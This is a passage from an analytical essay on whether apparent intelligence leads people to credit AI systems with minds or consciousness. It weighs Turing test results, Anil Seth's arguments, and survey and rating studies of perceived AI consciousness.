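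GPT-4 also improved when it judged 50 transcripts in a row with its earlier verdicts still in view. Its accuracy rose from 36% to 58%, again without feedback. On this smaller sample, it ended up more accurate than the human readers, who scored 48.6%. Rathi and colleagues write that GPT-4 matched the readers, but they cite 58.2% for the readers, which is the share of real people whom readers called human.

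## Do the findings show that intelligence does not drive attributions of mind?

Judges in Turing tests mostly make conversation and rarely set problems, and they usually explain their verdicts by how a witness wrote or treated them. A common explanation of why people see minds in machines is that clever behaviour makes them assume there is a mind behind it. The findings may only appear to conflict with this explanation, since judges are asked whether a witness is human, not whether it has a mind.

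### The claim and the argument against it

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gives a detailed version of the explanation in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and consciousness by whether it feels like anything to be that system. In principle, a system could have either without the other. Seth argues that people confuse the two because of three biases. Anthropocentrism makes people interpret everything by the human example, in which intelligence and consciousness happen to occur together. Human exceptionalism makes them treat abilities such as language as marks of a special human status. Anthropomorphism makes them project human qualities onto other things. So when a machine displays one ability that people regard as distinctively human, they tend to credit it with others.

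In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Seth lists understanding, "mindedness" and consciousness among the qualities that people add in this way. The 2025 article also predicts that people may become more inclined to judge machines conscious as the machines get smarter.

In 2026, for example, the biologist Richard Dawkins spent three days talking to Anthropic's chatbot Claude and could not believe that it wasn't conscious. In a reply for The Nerve, Seth writes that Claude's sentences about consciousness impressed Dawkins so much that it seemed incredible that anything without a conscious mind could produce them.

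Someone who doubts Seth's claim can argue from the Turing test results. If people credited machines with minds because the machines seemed intelligent, judges would look for intelligence, but they look mostly at style, personality and tone. On this argument, the claim is false, or at least exaggerated.

The evidence about what judges look at is fairly solid, but Jones and Bergen conclude from it only that judges' decisions involve more than "simply selecting the most intelligent-seeming agent". That conclusion is about which agents seem human, and extending it to which agents seem to have minds requires further assumptions, most of which are doubtful.

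### Two witnesses who both make sense

A judge in a three-party test has to tell two witnesses apart. If both can follow the conversation and answer sensibly, their intelligence won't distinguish them, however much the judge cares about it.

A judge might give each witness six points for making sense and one point for a casual manner, then pick the higher scorer as human. A formal person who makes sense scores 6 and beats a casual program that talks nonsense, which scores 1. But the same person loses to a language model that makes sense and writes casually, which scores 7. Manner alone decides between the person and the model, even though the judge gives sense six times as much weight. The judge would also mention manner when explaining the verdict, because both witnesses made sense.

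A defender of the argument can reply that the witnesses sometimes differed in ability. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, but without a persona it won about the same share of rounds. If judges had simply chosen the more intelligent witness, GPT-4o should have done much better.

This is good evidence that judges don't simply pick whoever seems cleverer. It is weaker evidence that they ignored intelligence, because GPT-4o was competent but also had a chatbot's usual manner. If the invented judge also takes off six points for sounding like an AI, GPT-4o scores 0, the same as a program that talks nonsense, even though the judge still gives it six points for making sense. A tie between the two programs could therefore mean that judges gave ability no weight, or that they gave it a lot and something else cancelled it out.

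### A person, a machine and a mind

Judging that a partner is human is different from judging that it has a mind, since a dog has a mind and isn't human. It also doesn't always mean judging the partner intelligent. The judge who took ELIZA for a "Typical confused person" thought it was human without being impressed by its intelligence. At the first Loebner Prize, a judge thought Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare expert, knew too much to be human.

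Kabbach separates intelligence, the ordinary faculty that most people share, from smartness, an ideal of correct and exceptional performance that real people fall short of. His main example of smartness is perfect spelling. In these terms, the judge who rejected Clay was reacting to smartness, and might still have expected a person to show ordinary understanding. Kabbach thought that models like ChatGPT were unlikely to pass a Turing test because their makers aim for smartness and have little use for a product that makes mistakes. He allowed that developers could train models on normal human mistakes, but expected this to be a serious scientific challenge. In the three-party study, however, a 187-word prompt was enough for a model to pass.

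The best defence of the argument here is that a Turing test involves only two kinds of witness, and most people think that one kind has a mind and the other doesn't. A judge who says "human" is then also saying that there is a mind at the other end. To see how far this goes, it helps to write out how likely a judge should think it is that a witness has a mind:

P(mind) = P(human) × P(mind given human) + P(machine) × P(mind given machine)

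Suppose a judge is certain that people have minds, gives machines a 6% chance of having one, and initially thinks the witness is equally likely to be a human or a machine. The judge's estimate that the witness has a mind is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.06, or 53%. The witness then produces a flawless sonnet in three seconds. The judge now gives only a 10% chance that the witness is human, but is impressed enough to raise the chance that such a machine has a mind from 6% to 30%. The estimate that the witness has a mind falls to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%.

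The sonnet made this judge five times as willing to attribute a mind to a machine, as Seth's claim predicts. A Turing test would record only that the judge answered "machine", because it measures the first term of the formula, the chance that the witness is human. Seth's claim is about the last term, the chance that a machine has a mind.

If a judge thinks machines almost certainly have no minds, the last term is close to zero and the two questions have nearly the same answer. But the cues for "human" may still lead to the attribution of a mind only indirectly. For example, a judge may take a typing error as evidence that the partner is a person, and then infer a mind because they believe people have minds. The judge needn't think that making typing errors is part of what having a mind consists of.

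### What the judges' behaviour adds

Judges' explanations may not describe what influenced them, so intelligence could have mattered more than they reported. A judge who wrote that "the conversation went smoother" may have been responding to a witness who understood what the judge meant, and one who wrote "can just tell" could have been responding to almost anything.

Defenders of the argument can point to the judges' questions instead of their explanations. Judges chose their own questions and rarely chose hard ones. This is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but it doesn't rule out the bias Seth describes, because a bias can affect judges' verdicts without affecting what they ask. An interviewer may favour tall candidates without ever asking their height. Similarly, judges could be swayed by signs of intelligence that they never set out to look for.

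The persona experiment is stronger evidence. Adding a prompt with instructions to appear less knowledgeable doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, while the model's underlying ability stayed the same.

That makes it very hard to argue that a model's ability alone determines whether people take it for human. But the claim under test is about how intelligent a system seems, which a prompt can also change. Judges might have thought the teenager seemed less intelligent than the eager, well-informed version, in which case apparent intelligence fell while the win rate rose. Or they might have thought the teenager seemed more intelligent because it had a dry sense of humour and didn't try to impress them. Jones and Bergen recorded which witness judges took for human and why, but they did not ask how intelligent each one seemed.

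### Humour and tact

The argument also assumes that personality and tone are separate from intelligence, which Seth's own account makes questionable. The Noema essay lists "navigating a tricky family situation" as an example of intelligent behaviour, along with solving a crossword and assembling furniture. Jones and Bergen likewise write that judges focused on the social, emotional and cultural aspects of intelligence. If they are right, asking for a joke tests intelligence as much as asking for a chess move does.

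People's ideas of what takes intelligence may also have changed. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) describes the AI effect, in which people assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine can do it, then decide that it never did. This has happened with arithmetic and chess. Jones and Bergen suggest that people may now see social intelligence as the human quality that is hardest for machines to copy. Judges who make small talk could therefore be testing for a kind of intelligence they think machines still mostly lack.

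The problem with this defence of Seth's claim is that no result could count against the claim. The 2025 article borrows a definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A witness's goal in a Turing test is to seem human, so on a generous reading of that definition, anything that helps the witness pass is intelligent, including a well-placed typing error or rudeness.

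Cues can reasonably be divided by what they require of the witness. A joke that picks up on the judge's last message requires the witness to have followed the conversation, while leaving off a full stop does not. Judges give reasons of both kinds, and researchers' categories don't separate them cleanly, since "humour" may refer to a well-timed reply or to a witness who says "lol". But "they had a typo" clearly describes an undemanding cue, and linguistic style is the largest category of reasons in all three of Jones and Bergen's studies. Even a broad definition of intelligence therefore excludes much of what judges mention.

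### What people say when the question is about mind

Psychologists have studied attributions of mind directly, and their results are a better test of Seth's claim than any Turing test. The usual starting point is *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a 2007 paper in *Science* by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. They asked people to compare characters such as a baby, a dog, a robot and an adult on a range of mental capacities, then used factor analysis, a method for finding which ratings vary together. The answers fell along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control) and experience (the capacity to feel things such as pain, hunger and fear). The dog scored well above the robot on experience.

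*Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (2026) explains that people see adults as high in both agency and experience, but usually grant machines some agency and little or no experience. People expect machines to compute and plan, so a machine that plans well fits their idea of a machine, while one that feels does not. Even young people seem to make this distinction. In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), children credited a chatbot called SmartBot with about as much ability to think and decide as a person called Ms. Shelby, but with less ability to experience things.

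The question is ambiguous between the two dimensions. Reasoning, planning and remembering are mental capacities, so anybody who thinks a system can reason has already credited it with part of a mind. For agency, then, the claim that apparent intelligence drives attributions of mind is true almost by definition. People could reasonably dispute the claim only for experience, or consciousness, which is what Seth means.

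Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents in July 2023 whether ChatGPT is conscious, and published the results in 2024. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated it from 1 (confident it had no conscious experience) to 100 (confident it did). A third chose 1, and the other 67% allowed at least some possibility of consciousness. More frequent users of such tools gave higher ratings.

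The 67% includes people who gave a rating as low as 2, so it doesn't show how strongly people believe this. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, later asked 410 US adults the same question, in the summer of 2024. They found that 57% gave a rating above 1, but the median was only 6 out of 100 and the mean was 21.5. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) describes people's attributions of consciousness to conversational AI as high. Given the median of 6, it would be more accurate to call them widespread but mostly weak.

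The same participants rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states, ten related to intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and planning, and ten related to experience, such as fear, pleasure and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. If seeming intelligent were enough to make people see a conscious mind, the ratings for consciousness should have been much closer to 59.

Colombatto and colleagues then tested which ratings predicted a person's answer about consciousness. Experience ratings predicted it strongly (coefficient 1.48) and intelligence ratings weakly (0.16). The ratio between these coefficients is only a rough guide, because the model also lets the effect of each rating depend on the other. A model with experience ratings alone did nearly as well as one with both; the data were less than five times as likely under the model with both. A model with intelligence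 ratings alone did far worse.

This result is not decisive, for two reasons. First, fear and pleasure are conscious experiences, so people who say that ChatGPT feels them have more or less said already that it is conscious, and the two sets of ratings should be expected to correlate. Second, if seeming intelligent leads people to think ChatGPT has feelings, and this leads them to call it conscious, then a model that holds the ratings of feelings constant would hide most of the influence of intelligence. The coefficient for intelligence could therefore be small even if Seth's claim is true.

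Participants' behaviour supports treating intelligence and experience as separate dimensions. They answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's choice. People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience took it slightly less often. So the two ratings don't simply reflect how much somebody likes ChatGPT.

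Comparing the two surveys also roughly tests Seth's prediction that smarter machines will seem more conscious. ChatGPT's models improved between July 2023 and August 2024, but the share of people who firmly denied it consciousness rose from 33% to 43%, and the mean consciousness rating fell from 25.6 to 21.5. The surveys show no sign of the predicted rise, though Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the samples differed in some way, and a year is a short time. In the later survey, people who often used companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious, while frequent use of ordinary chatbots made no clear difference. Talking to a machine that acts like a friend may encourage the belief that ChatGPT is conscious, or people who are open to that belief may be more likely to use companion apps.

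### Which sentences seem conscious

Those surveys asked about ChatGPT in general, whereas Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, studied particular passages of text. Three researchers scored 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus on eight features. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious the AI seemed in each one, from 1 to 5. Kang and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each person's 99 ratings. The features predicted the ratings of 82 people better than chance. The table shows the clearest results for those 82.

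| Feature of the passage | What it meant | Relation to perceived consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The AI treats itself as a distinct being and examines its own states | Mostly higher (significant for 39 people) |
| Emotionality | The AI expresses feelings of its own | Mostly higher (significant for 35 people) |
| Knowledge | The AI draws on extensive information | Mostly lower (significant for 39 people) |
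| Empathy | The AI recognizes other people's thoughts and feelings | No clear overall relation |
| Fluency | The language is sophisticated and apt, including humour and casual speech | Higher for some people, lower for others |

Displays of knowledge made the AI seem less conscious, the opposite of what a simple version of Seth's claim predicts. Logical reasoning, the one of the eight features closest to what people usually mean by intelligence, was not among the main influences.

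Passages that showed empathy made little difference to whether people saw the AI as conscious. Working out what somebody else feels is a demanding social skill, so this result suggests that people don't take social intelligence, such as tact, as a sign of consciousness. The AI's talk about its own feelings did matter, though it takes less skill because it doesn't depend on understanding anyone else.

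Humour and casual speech help persuade judges in a Turing test that a witness is human. Here they were part of fluency, a feature that raised perceived consciousness for some people and lowered it for others. The cues that make a witness seem human apparently differ from those that make a known machine seem conscious. So the Turing test results don't show that style drives attributions of mind, or that intelligence doesn't.

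Kang and colleagues' conclusion that intelligence and consciousness are independent dimensions in people's judgments is stronger than their data support. Every passage came from the same capable model, so all of them presumably made sense. Like a Turing test between two competent witnesses, the study can't show the effect of a quality that hardly varies. Nobody rated passages from ELIZA for comparison, and nobody rated how intelligent the AI seemed in each passage. The features also occurred naturally and overlapped, so the AI may have seemed less conscious in a passage full of facts because of something else about the passage. Self-reflection is also hard to classify, because Seth's claim is partly about "higher" cognition, and thinking about one's own thinking is a good example.

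People also differed a great deal in what they responded to. Kang and colleagues sorted the 82 participants into seven groups, including one that responded mainly to emotion, one to self-reflection and one to unexpected remarks. The knowledge effect was strong in two of the groups. An average across all the participants may therefore describe few of them well.

After finishing the passages, participants rated how likely it was that the AI had subjective consciousness. About 46% chose 4 or 5 out of 5, a much larger share than in the American surveys. The two populations may differ, or the gap may arise because the Koreans had just read 99 excerpts, some of them full of feeling and self-examination, whereas the Americans were thinking about ChatGPT in general. People who knew more about language models, or used them more often, also gave higher ratings (correlations of 0.34 and 0.31), so understanding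 how these systems work evidently doesn't stop people from seeing consciousness in them.

In a follow-up study, *AI models as consciousness attributors* (Kang and Kim, 2026), nine language models rated the same 99 passages 30 times each. In 268 of the 270 runs, the pattern of ratings was closest to that of the people who responded most to self-reflection. The result adds no new evidence about human judges, but it rules out using language models as substitutes for human raters, because researchers would find only one of the seven patterns that people show.

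### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

Psychologists who ask whether a machine seems conscious because it seems intelligent treat these as separate impressions, one of which may cause the other. Turing argued that the impression of intelligence itself depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing being judged. Gonçalves quotes this from "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", the last section of Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. If we can explain and predict what something does, Turing wrote, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person might therefore find a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, did not.

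Turing illustrated this with chess. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) describes his setup, in which a weak player sits in a room and plays either another weak player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a human operator works through by hand. Turing said that the first player might find it quite hard to tell which opponent it was, and that he had tried something like this himself. He also wrote that playing against such a machine gives a definite feeling of competing with "something alive".

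That remark is some of the better evidence for Seth's claim, although it is only one man's impression. Chess moves have no slang, warmth or spelling, so if a player feels the presence of something alive, it can only be because of how the moves respond to the player's own.

Turing's point about prediction may also help explain Kang and colleagues' results. Most people think a computer produces facts by looking them up, so a paragraph of information gives them little temptation to imagine anything more. An AI that describes its own uncertainty is harder to explain this way. But predictability can also lead people to attribute a mind. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) sets out an argument for crediting chatbots with mental states because doing so lets people predict them so well. Someone who treats ChatGPT as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals can usually guess what it will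 say. Perhaps knowing a machine's rules makes people less inclined to see a mind in it, while predicting it from its apparent beliefs and goals makes them more inclined to.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot bases her reading of the Turing test on the 1948 remark. In *Rethinking Turing's Test* (2013), she argues that Turing regarded intelligence as a response-dependent property, one that depends on how observers react. Colour is the standard comparison. On one view, for a tomato to be red is simply for it to look red to normal people in normal light. Likewise, on Proudfoot's reading, a machine is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. The test provides the equivalent of normal light and measures the interrogator's response.

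If Proudfoot is right, judges who go by tone can't be faulted for looking at the wrong thing, because there is no further fact about intelligence for them to miss. But the definition requires the machine to appear *intelligent*, and judges in modern tests say only which witness appears human. The judge who took ELIZA for a confused person shows that a machine can appear human without appearing intelligent. To apply Proudfoot's reading to these experiments, researchers would need to ask judges whether the witnesses appear intelligent.

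Michael Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing tied intelligence to people's responses, but thinks Proudfoot has misunderstood how. In Wheeler's view, the responses pick out a property but don't determine its nature. For example, people once picked out water by its look and taste, and chemists later discovered what it was. On this view, we can use judges' reactions to decide where to look for intelligence, but the judges could be quite wrong about what it is.

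Gonçalves gives the judge's response a smaller role. On his reading, Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn enough to master human language, because critics of the day insisted that no machine ever would. Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's author, then shifted the question in the 1960s to how easily a simple program could fool people. Gonçalves points out that Turing wanted the machine's human failings to come from learning, without special "coaching", and called it cheating to arrange a machine's education so that it would turn out exactly as planned. Gonçalves accepts that language models can now pass the test. This is hard to reconcile with Turing's objection to coaching when a prompt tells GPT-4.5 what age to be and where to leave out apostrophes.

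These readings differ on what Turing meant, and none of them can settle what makes people see minds. But the 1948 remark raises a possibility missing from both Seth's claim and the argument against it. A quick, apt and slightly surprising reply might make a witness seem both intelligent and conscious. Ratings of the two would then rise and fall together, even though neither impression caused the other.

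### How much of the claim survives

The evidence doesn't fit well with the strong claim that people see more consciousness in a system the more intelligent it seems. People rate ChatGPT's intelligence highly and its consciousness near the bottom of the scale, and a passage that displays an AI's knowledge tends to make it seem less conscious. But this evidence comes from surveys and from Kang and colleagues' passages, and the Turing tests add little to it.

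The findings better support a weaker claim, that a system may need to hold a conversation before people think of it as having a mind, but ability beyond that point adds little on its own. Verdicts about who is human followed this pattern in the 2024 experiment, where judges took GPT-3.5 for human far more often than ELIZA and about as often as GPT-4. The GPT models also had a persona and ELIZA did not, so ELIZA's low rate isn't due to incoherence alone. As for attributions of mind, *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that people regularly ascribe beliefs and intentions to artificial systems even while acknowledging that the systems have none. They did so most reliably when a system used language and responded to what they had said.

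People seem to require little coherence from a conversational partner before they attribute a mind to it, and how much they require depends on whether they can find an excuse for incoherent replies. Some of ELIZA's first users credited it with understanding, and psychiatrists couldn't pick out PARRY, the simulated paranoid patient, even when it replied at random. It may matter more to people that a partner responds to them in some way than that its replies make sense.

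A model's ability can also affect judgments without being a cue. GPT-4.5 did better than LLaMa with the same persona prompt, probably because it played the part better. Judges could respond to the character without noticing or valuing the model's intelligence. The same could be true of consciousness, since a more capable model can describe its supposed feelings more convincingly and stay consistent for longer. If that is what sways people, Seth's prediction that smarter machines will seem more conscious could come true without anyone inferring consciousness from intelligence.

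Seth's own examples suggest that something narrower than intelligence drives attributions of mind. In his Noema essay, he notes that nobody seems to think AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is conscious, although it is built rather like a language model. Seth takes this to show that language has a special power over our intuitions. But unlike Claude, AlphaFold also never mentions itself. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this difference may matter a good deal, since all their passages were in language, yet people responded very differently to facts and to self-reflection. Dawkins talked with Claude about consciousness, so the sentences that impressed him were both clever and about having a mind. He might not have been impressed by three days of equally clever conversation about proteins.
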